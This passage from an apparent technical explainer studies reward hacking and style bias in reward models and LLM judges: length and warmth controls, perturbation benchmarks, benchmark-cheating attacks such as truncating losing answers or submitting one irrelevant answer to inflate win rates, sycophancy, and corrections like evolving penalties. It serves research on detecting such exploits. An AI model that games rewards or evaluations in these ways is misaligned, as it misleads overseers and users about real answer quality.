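| Explanation | 700 | 3 | 0.2 |

Over all four answers, the correlation between length and the original reward is 0.89. A fitted straight line rises by 0.4 points per 100 words, and subtracting it brings the pooled correlation to zero. But the shorter answer to each prompt, which had tied with the longer one, now scores 0.8 points higher. Best-of-N would choose the shorter answer every time. In reinforcement learning with $\beta=0.1$, the odds of producing the shorter answer rather than the longer one would rise by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000.

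If the rewards were 1 instead of 3 for the explanation and 3 for the fact, the fitted line would slope downward, and subtracting it would give the longer answer to each prompt a lead of 0.8 points. This could explain the opposite results on GSM8K, where harder problems probably need longer solutions and may receive lower rewards, though Lamparth and colleagues didn't test this.

Differences between prompts don't affect training, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answers training makes more likely. A correction should therefore compare only answers to the same prompt. The probe does this, and so do the regressions behind AlpacaEval and Arena, which use the difference between two answers to one question. They avoid the error of comparing answers across prompts but can still miss a shift in other features.

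### Has any published correction passed?

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to certify success:

| Evidence | Papers |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality of the trained or selected answers rose, but other biases were not fully measured | 12 |
| No isolated measurement of the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

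Two of the five papers in the first row are there because of the re-test, not their own results. Another proposed balancing the training data so that longer answers don't win more often. When Bu and colleagues tried this, a model judge preferred the resulting policy in 25% of comparisons and an ordinary policy in 45%. The resulting policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, so the method had greatly overcorrected for length.

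The twelve papers in the second row include those by Zhao and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues. Most of the twelve measured no bias other than the one they targeted. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) went further and also counted refusals of harmless requests, which were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common with the corrected reward. None of the 30 papers measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

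The survey doesn't show that 30 corrections failed. Twelve papers have evidence of improvement, and most of the authors could not have known of a standard that Lamparth and colleagues proposed only in 2026. The standard is also very strict if applied literally. In the Gaussian model, a correction for length leaves confidence completely unchanged only if length and confidence are uncorrelated. Real features are rarely uncorrelated, so with enough data almost any correction would count as having side effects.

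Lamparth and colleagues allow for this by ignoring changes smaller than the margin of error, but a small, noisy study then passes more easily than a large one because its margins are wider. Testing many features creates the opposite problem. With ten independent features and a 5% false-positive rate for each, an evaluator would find at least one false side effect about 40% of the time.

Asking developers to report how far each likely bias moved, with its uncertainty, is more reasonable than asking them to show that nothing moved. They could skip this step if they could measure true quality perfectly, because any harm from overconfidence would already lower the quality score. But the judge that measures quality may itself give overconfident answers higher scores. For best-of-N, the check takes modest effort if a developer already has both versions of the reward, since they can apply both to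 the same sampled answers and compare the ones each version selects.

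## How can perturbation tests show whether a control still works?

A perturbation test deliberately changes either an answer's style or its substance and checks how the score responds. If the control still works, the adjusted score barely moves when only the style changes and falls when the substance gets worse.

Perturbation tests have three levels of difficulty. At the lowest, the evaluator makes one fixed change, such as asking a model for longer or shorter answers. At the middle level, the evaluator rewrites answers in many ways that keep their meaning. At the highest, the evaluator uses a search or a short training run to look for anything that raises the adjusted score.

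A control's passing one level of testing is weak evidence that it will pass the next. Asking for longer answers changes length, which a length control already includes. A set of rewrites covers more features, but only those that somebody thought of, while a search keeps any change that raises the score. The flattering phrase from the earlier example appears in one answer in a thousand and adds 0.5 points. If each of 28 rewrites had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it, the set would miss it 97% of the time, but reinforcement learning at $\beta=0.1$ would still put it into 13% of answers.

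### Asking for longer or shorter answers

Dubois and colleagues tested AlpacaEval by adding an instruction to the prompt. One version asked for as much detail as possible. The other asked the model to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information. These are the win rates for four of the models:

| Model | Brief: raw | Brief: LC | No instruction: raw | No instruction: LC | Detailed: raw | Detailed: LC |
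|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

The adjustment shrank GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10, but Claude 2.1's only fell from 15 to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. This is partly because the adjustment also raised the latter two models' win rates, and the same advantage adds more points when the win rate is closer to 50%. On the log-odds scale, Claude 2.1's range fell from 1.16 to 0.67 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.61 to 0.41.

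A one-line instruction asking for detail could therefore still improve a model's position. It raised Claude 2.1's length-controlled (LC) win rate from five points below that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to level with it.

### Cutting off the losing answers

The truncation test described earlier is also a fixed change, but it targets the correction itself. Cutting the losing answers to a few characters turned a raw win rate of 3.7% into an LC win rate of 25.9%, or 12.2% with the penalty on the length coefficient. Dubois and colleagues compared the other adjustments on both tests. In this table, variation is the standard deviation across the three prompts relative to the mean, and the last column gives the gain over the raw win rate:

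| Score | Variation across prompts | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled, with penalty | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Divided by a function of length | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 points |

The last two scores did equally well with the prompts but very differently under truncation, so even two tests at the same level can give different results.

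The length-balanced score is fragile because it gives the group of longer answers the same weight as the group of shorter ones, even when one group is tiny. In a constructed example with 805 answers, a developer keeps 30 that are slightly longer than the baseline's and win 90% of the time, and shortens the other 775, which then always lose. The raw win rate is 3.4%, but the balanced score is 45%, the average of 90% for the longer answers and 0% for the shorter ones. Dividing the raw win rate by a function of length doesn't give a small group extra weight, so the score stays low as long as the adjustment is modest.

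A length control has to give some credit back to short answers, which gives developers a reason to shorten answers that would have lost anyway. The raw score doesn't have this weakness, because a truncated answer loses without getting any credit for being short. The same problem can arise with a control for any feature. If an adjustment gives credit to answers that lack warmth, a developer can remove warmth where doing so lowers the raw score least.

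The attack as tested would not have improved a model's LC win rate. The 2023 versions of GPT-4 had LC win rates of 30% to 38% without it, above the attack's scores of 12.2% and 25.9%. Only the attack's length-balanced score, about 44.5%, was higher than those win rates. A developer who cut fewer answers might do better.

### Rewriting answers without changing their meaning

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of rewrite to the items in RewardBench, each of which pairs a better answer with a worse one. They then measured how much less often a reward model preferred the better answer. Some rewrites follow a template, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text or a meaningless sentence at the end. Others imitate natural variation with paraphrases, typos or translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to a subject, such as renaming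 the variables in computer code. Most rewrites treat both answers alike, so even one that makes the text uglier shouldn't change which answer is better.

All ten reward models lost accuracy, in some cases to below 50%. The most accurate of the seven classifier models, which give each answer a numerical score, lost first place after 18 of the 28 rewrites. A developer choosing a reward model by its RewardBench score could easily have picked a different one if the benchmark had been rewritten in a way that should not matter.

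In RewardBench's math items, the correct answer always has its final result in a LaTeX box, and the wrong answer always has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model still usually scored the correct answer higher, but some of its original accuracy came from the format.

A failure on these tests doesn't mean a policy will learn to exploit the weakness during training. A policy is unlikely to learn to surround its answers with quotation marks or fill them with typos unless it already sometimes does so. Wu and colleagues also checked only a small number of the paraphrases and translations by hand, so some may have changed the meaning.

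They also trained a reward model to resist rewrites, by penalizing any difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of that answer. This table compares it with a reward model trained in the ordinary way:

| Type of item | Ordinary training: original items | Rewritten | Paraphrase training: original items | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
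| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The paraphrase-trained model lost less accuracy in every row. On safety, however, it was worse both before and after the rewrites, so its smaller drop doesn't help users. Wu and colleagues therefore say that robustness should be measured alongside quality.

The improvement also held when each reward model was used to pick the best of 64 answers. A language model judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons, and stricter control for length didn't change the overall result.

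*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used reWordBench to compare methods of training reward models. A public list of 28 rewrites could become a target too, since a reward model trained on all of them might still fail on a new one. Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases, so the other rewrites remained a fair test.

### Damaging the substance and keeping the style

A metric that gave every answer the same score would pass any test that changes only style. To catch such a metric, the evaluator also needs a test that makes the answer wrong without changing its style.

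*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combined both tests. GPT-4o wrote the right answers and, for most types of question, the wrong ones too, so the two had similar styles. In one pair, about the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment, the answers differ only in one word, which is "superposition" in the right answer and "entanglement" in the wrong one. A reward model gave the right answer 4.48 points and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

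Liu and colleagues then made three versions of every answer (short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown) and compared each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one. The table gives the share of comparisons that the right answer won for three of the nearly 40 reward models, all from 2024 or earlier:

| Reward model | Right answer has the richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has the richer style |
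|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, but when the wrong answer was longer and more heavily formatted, it scored the right answer higher only 46.6% of the time. The extra length and formatting roughly canceled the advantage of being right. On math and code, the right answer won only 28.4% and 30.7% of these comparisons.

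The middle column measures sensitivity to substance, and the difference between the outer columns measures sensitivity to style. For SOLAR the difference has the opposite sign, which suggests a preference for plain answers, though a length control that overshoots would produce the same pattern. After a successful adjustment, the three figures should be close together, and the middle one should not have fallen.

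RM-Bench varies only length and markdown, so a score could pass it and still reward warmth. The houseplant answers can serve as a test for that. In this constructed case, the adjustment has removed the effect of length, confidence and warmth still add 0.6 points, and changing the diagnosis from overwatering to underwatering costs 0.4:

| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1.0 | 0.6 |
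| Warm answer | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Within each row, the correct diagnosis scores higher, so a test that holds style constant would not reveal a problem. But the warm wrong answer scores higher than the plain correct one. To detect this, an evaluator has to think of testing warmth and then score all four versions.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark predicts training results, using four reward models and the policies trained on them with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO. Across math, code and safety tasks, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy performance was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Even the higher figure could be due to chance, since it had a p-value of 0.07 and came from only four reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench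 score produced the weakest policy. Tests on fixed answers are useful for rejecting a bad control, but they are a poor substitute for optimizing against the control.

### Searching for whatever raises the score

Wu and colleagues designed their rewrites by hand, without fitting them to any reward model, and expect learned rewrites to do more damage. Results from two deliberate attacks support this. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi et al., 2026) found that using a search to choose style changes raised judges' scores, and that the gains were almost the same after style control. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) found that an irrelevant answer, repeated for every prompt, could reach an LC win rate of 86.5%, almost ten points above its raw win rate.

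The LC win rate had done fairly well in the verbosity test earlier that year, so doing well under fixed changes did not show that a metric could withstand a search. Ordinary training is less extreme than an attack because the KL penalty keeps the policy near answers it would already write. For most developers, the relevant test is therefore to optimize a normal model against the adjusted score, with about as much optimization pressure as they intend to use, and examine its answers.

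### A protocol for testing a control

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two reference policies and measuring the answers after optimization. Together with the results above, their advice leads to this procedure:

1. **Fix the rules.** Before any optimization, the developer writes down which features to measure, how to measure correctness, how much pressure to apply and what change would count as a failure. Someone who has already seen the results can too easily find a reason to excuse them.

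2. **Choose two reference policies from different model families.** The same correction can help one policy and harm another, as the impossibility theorem showed. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Malik and colleagues that good benchmark scores may not carry over to PPO when the reward model and policy come from different families.

3. **Optimize each policy against both scores.** One run uses the raw score and the other the adjusted score, with everything else the same. The difference between them shows the effect of the control, while a comparison with the starting model would mix it with the other effects of training.

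4. **Raise the pressure in steps.** With best-of-N sampling, the developer can generate 256 answers per prompt once and use subsets of them for smaller values of $N$. A short reinforcement learning run is a better test if the developer plans to train that way, because it can make a rare habit common. It should include a comparison at equal KL divergence as well as at equal $\beta$, since removing a feature can change the scale of the reward.

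5. **Measure features that the control doesn't target.** Lamparth and colleagues suggest length, confidence and sycophancy as a minimum. Length belongs on the list even for a length control, because the correction may overshoot. The earlier experiments give reasons to add warmth, refusals and the number of factual claims.

6. **Measure correctness without the judge.** Questions with known answers are the simplest choice. The model should write its own answers to some of them, because the multiple-choice test missed the damage in the GRPO experiment. For advice or explanations, experts can check the claims without knowing which score selected the answer.

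7. **Repeat the perturbation tests on the optimized answers.** A control may handle the starting model's warmth correctly and fail on the stronger warmth that appears after training. Rewriting the new answers in a plain tone, and separately inserting errors into them, shows whether the adjusted score still responds as it should.

The fourth step matters because a control can look good at low pressure and fail later. The earlier constructed case, in which users lose half the square of any shift in confidence, gives these figures, with the best-of-N formula as an approximate measure of pressure:

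| Number of answers | Pressure in nats | Rise in adjusted score | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | +0.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | +0.44 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | +0.19 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | −0.14 |

A developer who tested only best-of-16 would see a clear improvement over the starting model. Testing at several pressures also shows the fall from 0.44 to 0.19, which is an early warning. The highest pressure tested should therefore exceed the pressure in actual use.

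### How strict should the thresholds be?

Lamparth and colleagues' default rule ignores changes smaller than the margin of error, which favors small studies because their margins are wider. They also mention thresholds set as a fraction of the original level. A developer can avoid favoring small studies by deciding in advance how large a loss is acceptable and passing the control only if the whole confidence interval stays within that limit.

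Suppose the limit is a loss of 2 percentage points in accuracy, and the answers selected by the raw and adjusted scores differ in correctness on 10% of questions. With 100 questions, the 95% interval is about ±6 points, so an observed loss of 5 points would count as no change under the default rule but fail under the stricter one. With 1,000 questions, the interval is ±2 points, and the control passes the stricter rule only if the observed loss is almost zero. With 4,000, the interval is ±1 point, and the control passes with an observed loss of up to 1 point.

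The same rule works for the other features. Because the control has to stay within the limit on every feature, testing more features makes a sound control more likely to fail by chance but doesn't make a false pass more likely. Each measurement therefore needs enough data. Training runs also need several random seeds, and the four in the GRPO experiment were too few to settle the effect of the milder penalty.

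### What would a pass not prove?

According to Lamparth and colleagues, a pass shows only "no substitution within the measured panel". The correctness measure is also incomplete, since a model can answer trivia accurately and still give bad advice.

The result also applies only to the prompts, reference policies and optimization pressure used in the test. With 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a habit that occurs in one answer in a million has about a 23% chance of appearing at all. A long training run generates more answers and can reinforce the habit once it appears. A deliberate attacker may find answers that neither sampling nor ordinary training would produce.

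A pass becomes weaker evidence that the control works each time the developer revises the control and reruns the same test. Some revisions will pass by luck, and others will fit the particular features and questions in the test. The developer should therefore set aside one reference policy and a set of questions until the control is final, then run the test on them once.

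## Does adding more controls solve the problem?

Adding controls can improve a metric, but a policy can still score higher by exploiting something the controls don't cover. The most successful remedies so far update the reward as the policy changes, but even these need a separate measure of quality to show that they worked.

### Longer lists of features

The easiest remedy is to add variables to the regression, as LMArena did when it added sentiment to its controls for length and markdown. The feature-shift formula shows why this can help. Suppose a reward gives equal weight to 20 uncorrelated features, and only one of them is quality. With a budget of 1 nat, every feature rises by $\sqrt{2/20}\approx0.32$ standard deviations. If a control removes the reward for 18 of the 19 other features, quality and the one feature that the control missed each rise by 1.0 standard deviation, about three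 times as much as before.

A longer list also makes the style weights harder to estimate, because many style features rise and fall together, which statisticians call collinearity. If word count and sentence count have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight is about 3.2 times as large as it would be without the correlation. The correction is still fairly precise for a model that writes more words and more sentences, because the data contain many such answers. It is about six times less precise for a model that writes more words but fewer sentences. Few existing models may write that way, but optimization can produce unusual combinations. Collecting more votes reduces this error, but not the bias from omitted or badly measured features.

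Adding controls also worsens over-control. If ten independent features each have a correlation of only 0.2 with quality, together they predict 40% of the variation in quality, so subtracting everything they predict from the reward also removes that 40%. With 25 such features, the subtraction would remove all of the variation in quality.

The list of possible controls also has no natural end. Evaluators can control for a feature only after somebody has noticed it. LMArena, for example, added its sentiment control about eight months after its control for length and markdown. Some features may never occur to anyone, like the letter patterns that passed on a judge's favorite animal in Kim and Choi's experiments. According to Lamparth and colleagues, correcting several biases at once doesn't avoid their impossibility theorem if the developer still checks the result only on audit answers.

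### Penalties written during training

Instead of guessing the features in advance, a developer can look for them while the policy trains. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, built a system called Dynalize that does this automatically. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their rewards. It looks for undesirable habits in the answers that scored above their group's average, and describes at most one new habit as a penalty. A smaller model then checks every training answer against all the active penalties. The reward becomes

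$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counseling and short stories. They measured quality with a separate benchmark for each task, scored from 1 to 6 for counseling and from 0 to 100 for stories:

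| Training | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, final step | Reward model's score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The runs without penalties earned higher rewards but ended with worse answers. About 60% of the counseling replies in the unpenalized run came to start with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic". The system found 20 habits in counseling, including stacked questions, too many dashes and long explanations nobody had asked for. At the end of training, the unpenalized model's replies averaged more than four of these habits, while the penalized model's averaged fewer than two.

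GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so it could have favored answers that avoided the habits it had penalized. When two other models judged the same counseling conversations, the penalized run still ended well ahead. However, all three judges are language models and could share a bias. The largest gain was also on the part of the benchmark that rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic, which is close to what the penalties target. Gains in clinical accuracy and ethical conduct were smaller.

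The method can react only to habits that have already appeared. Replies that began with "Okay" spread just as fast in the penalized run until a penalty covered them. Waiting too long could make a penalty useless, because GRPO compares answers within a group. If all 16 answers to a prompt show the same habit, they all lose the same 0.5 points, so the penalty doesn't favor any of them. Checking the answers adds the most work. At 512 answers per step, the smaller model checked about 102,000 in each run.

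### Retraining the reward model on known exploits

Training the reward model to stop rewarding the habits already discovered seems like a permanent fix. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counseling. They paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalty with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one, and labeled the penalty-free replies as better. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000.

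The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, almost the same as the original's 78.48%. When a policy was trained against the new model, the reward again kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The penalties Dynalize found in this run were mostly different from the earlier ones.

This is close to a direct demonstration of bias substitution. The developers knew which habits the first policy had exploited and trained against all of them, but the next policy mostly exploited others. Test accuracy did not reveal this, as expected from a check on fixed answers. The evidence comes from one task and one retrained reward model. The better reply in each new pair also had to score well under the old reward model, which may have preserved some of that model's other preferences.

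More general attempts to make reward models robust have a related limit. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that when a policy's biased answers are also its better ones, repeated retraining and specialized reward models lower quality whenever they reduce the bias.

### Removing a bias inside the reward model

The linear probe from *One Bias After Another* removes a feature's direction from the reward model's internal activity, a method called null-space projection. If $p$ is that direction, scaled to length one, and $h$ is the activity for a new answer, the reward model scores

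$$h' = h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

Nothing along $p$ can then affect the score. Several directions can go at once, after a step that makes them perpendicular to each other.

The method also reduced two biases besides length. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt, and expressing doubt in a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing the direction for doubt reduced this bias in all five models. In three of them, the method also reduced the preference for answers in a certain position in a list.

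When a user suggested a wrong answer, reward models that could otherwise pick the right one chose the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this sycophancy without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. This is another case of over-control, because the reward model represents useful and harmful agreement in nearly the same way. The reward models also had weak preferences for the writing styles of particular language models, which the paper classes as too complex for a linear fix.

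Even when a control successfully removes a style signal, it can make the reward model worse. One test measured how well a reward model's preference for a "high confidence" label over a "low confidence" one correlates with its ability to get the answer right. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, apparently because the second model used some of the removed information.

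Combining the corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also passed most of the best-of-64 tests described earlier, but these experiments did not include training a policy against it. Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiment used one of these five reward models, so an obvious next test would be to repeat it with the directions for both length and doubt removed. If the policy still became overconfident, the reward model's bias against doubt would be a less likely cause.

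### Separating causes from style

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid listing the biases. Their reward model, CausalRM, splits its internal description of an answer into two parts, and only the "causal" part can affect the reward. A second predictor estimates human preferences from the other part, and training changes the split until that predictor fails. A third component reconstructs the original description from both parts, which prevents the model from discarding information.

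This doesn't guarantee that length ends up in the non-causal part. If people chose longer answers in the training data, length helps predict their choices, and the second predictor is meant to remove such information from the non-causal part. Training also limits how much information the causal part can hold, which may push out weaker cues. But preference data alone can't show whether people chose an answer because of its length or its content, so the case for CausalRM depends on its test results.

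CausalRM did well on both bias tests. On math answers, its average reward barely changed with length. In the other test, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" came before 80% of the chosen answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on test pairs in which the phrase appeared at random, while CausalRM lost 1.7. This test measures reliance on a fixed opening phrase, which is easier to isolate than agreement with a user's mistakes, though Yang and colleagues call it a test of sycophancy.

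They also used PPO to train policies against CausalRM and three other reward models. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier attempts to give a reward model a cleaner internal description of answers. The table shows averages on two sets of math problems with known answers, where the policy scored 66.9% before this training:

| Reward model | Accuracy at picking the better answer | Trained policy's accuracy |
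|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than two points worse than the ordinary reward model at picking answers, but the policy trained against it was almost 20 points worse than the one trained against the ordinary model. With CausalRM, the reward and the policy's accuracy rose together throughout training. This is good evidence that the policy wasn't reward hacking in math, where the correct answers don't depend on a judge.

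The evidence for conversation is weaker. A language model judge rated the CausalRM policy better than the ordinary one in 54.8% of comparisons and worse in 12.1%, with the rest tied. Warmer or more confident answers could account for part of this large lead.

### Rewriting both answers before judging

The controls above adjust a score that style has already influenced. Another approach removes the difference in style before the judge sees the answers. This addresses a larger problem than the common practice of swapping the order of the two answers does. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges, compared with up to 0.76 for markdown.

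*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) includes a procedure for rewriting two answers in a common style. A language model first answers the question without seeing the candidates. It is then prompted to rewrite both candidates in the style of its own answer while keeping their meaning. A set of questions then checks whether the essence of the answers is in the right place and whether the model copied the style faithfully. These checks can catch a failed rewrite, but passing them is weak evidence that every fact, number and exception survived.

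A rewrite can easily add something the original doesn't say. In an example from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), the task is to make the phrase "3.11 > 3.8" sound positive, and the sample rewrite includes the words "a delightful testament to steady progress and improvement". If rewriting damages even 5% of answers at random, almost 10% of pairwise comparisons include at least one damaged answer.

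Some words affect both the style and the substance of an answer. In the houseplant example, overwatering is the "likely" cause in the plain answer and "definitely" the cause in the warm one. Rewriting both answers to sound certain removes honest doubt, but if the wording is left alone, the judge can still favor the more confident answer. Evaluators could measure the damage from rewriting by inserting known errors into answers and checking whether the judge still detects them afterward.

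Rewriting creates another problem in training. If the judge sees only the rewritten version, a clear answer scores no higher than a rambling one with the same content, even though the user reads the original.

### Randomizing style

A randomized experiment measures the effect of style without requiring every answer to be rewritten. The evaluator takes a sample of answers, changes one feature of each at random, and sees how often the change alters the verdict. In the earlier constructed example of reasoning and padding, the regression gave length a weight of 0.5, although the judge's preference for length was only 0.2. Adding padding at random would recover the correct weight. Subtracting the effect of length at that weight would leave the model that reasons more with its full lead of 0.6 and the padded model with no lead.

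However, randomizing length does not remove warmth's effect on votes. It breaks the correlation between length and warmth, so the length control no longer removes any of warmth's effect by accident. Each feature therefore needs its own experiment, and small effects take many votes to detect. If a change in style raises the win rate from 50% to 52.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,100 votes for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Each experiment also has to change one feature without changing the others. A program can strip out markdown without changing the words, but making an answer warmer usually means rewriting it.

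### Limits on how far the policy moves

Any of these controls will stay effective longer if the policy moves less. The usual way to limit movement is a KL penalty, which restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO runs had one throughout. A tighter limit reduces both the damage from an omitted feature and the improvement in quality.

Early stopping takes little effort and can work surprisingly well. In Baldo and colleagues' counseling run without penalties, stopping at the best checkpoint would have given a benchmark score of 3.69 instead of 3.37. That gain is about three-quarters of the difference between the final scores of the runs with and without penalties. The figure for stories is similar.

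This estimate is somewhat too high, because it uses the same benchmark to choose the checkpoint and to score it. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and each measured score had an independent random error of 0.05 points, the highest score would on average be 0.09 points too high. The developer therefore needs another evaluation that isn't used to choose checkpoints or training recipes.

A likelihood anchor limits movement in a different way. DPO can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers while moving the policy toward answers unlike either. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, this contributed to the collapse to 75 characters. Qian repaired it by also training the model to produce the chosen essays themselves, with the loss

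$$L=L_{\mathrm{DPO}}-w\,\frac{1}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c\mid x)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen essay and $|y_c|$ its length. The added term pulls the policy back toward the typical length of the chosen essays. At $w=0.1$, the median length recovered to 156 characters according to the paper's table and 213 according to its text, and the model kept its more colloquial style. At $w=0.3$, most of the improvement in style disappeared. Qian tried only these two values on one small model. The anchor also didn't remove the judge's preference for shorter essays, which could reappear under stronger optimization.

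### Updating the reward as the policy changes

A change in the policy can make a fixed reward wrong. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tested this in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* with a reward based on eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and a language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learned to distinguish expert answers, written by GPT-5.1, from the policy's own. Answers received a higher reward the more they looked like an expert's.

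In one run, they fixed the classifier before training. In another, they kept refitting it to the policy's latest answers. Both runs started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained on the expert answers, and both had a KL penalty:

| | Fixed reward | Updated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 574 rising to 1,480 | about 648 |
| Win rate against the original model, all eight features | 58.1% | 85.8% |
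| Win rate against the original model, length left out | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The expert answers averaged 532 tokens. The fixed classifier had learned to associate length with expertise, so the policy wrote longer and longer answers until the classifier rated them as more expert than the experts' own. With updates, the classifier soon learned to associate very long answers with the policy and stopped rewarding them.

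Leaving length out of the reward worked almost as well, even with a fixed classifier, so removing one feature solved most of the problem in this case. That may be because the reward depended on only seven other features, which left the policy few alternatives to exploit. An ordinary reward model takes the whole text as input and can respond to far more features. A language model also produced the helpfulness rating, so warmth or confidence could still have raised it.

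The expert answers show when answers have become too long. A style control has no such reference point, so refitting it requires new judgments of the policy's latest answers. Data from Meta suggest that these judgments can go out of date quickly. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.2% of the next month's. After retraining with the new data, it agreed on 72.1% of the October comparisons. Refitting corrects the weights of known features but doesn't add missing ones.

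### Monitoring style in a deployed product

Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tracked features such as length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases in chosen and rejected answers, in the samples it accepted and rejected for training, and in the model's output after each training stage. It also filtered preference pairs by their difference in length and emoji count. Meta changed the list of features as new patterns appeared.

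Version 12 shows why a developer needs more than one measure. A reward model scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In a seven-day randomized experiment, a measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%, while the share of users who engaged at all barely changed. Emoji use had also jumped. Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data, and the next three versions did better.

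Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning of overfitting. The 65% limit is a rule of thumb based on a few versions of one product. Still, it is unusual and sensible because it treats a very high score as a reason for concern.

Monitoring didn't return every feature to where it started. Nie and colleagues report that emoji use settled at a more appropriate level, but the share of answers with emojis was still more than three times as high in version 15 as in version 1. The share with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which they consider an improvement. The experiments with users are a valuable outside check on the reward model, but they measure engagement, so a warmer tone that kept people chatting without making the answers better would still look like progress.
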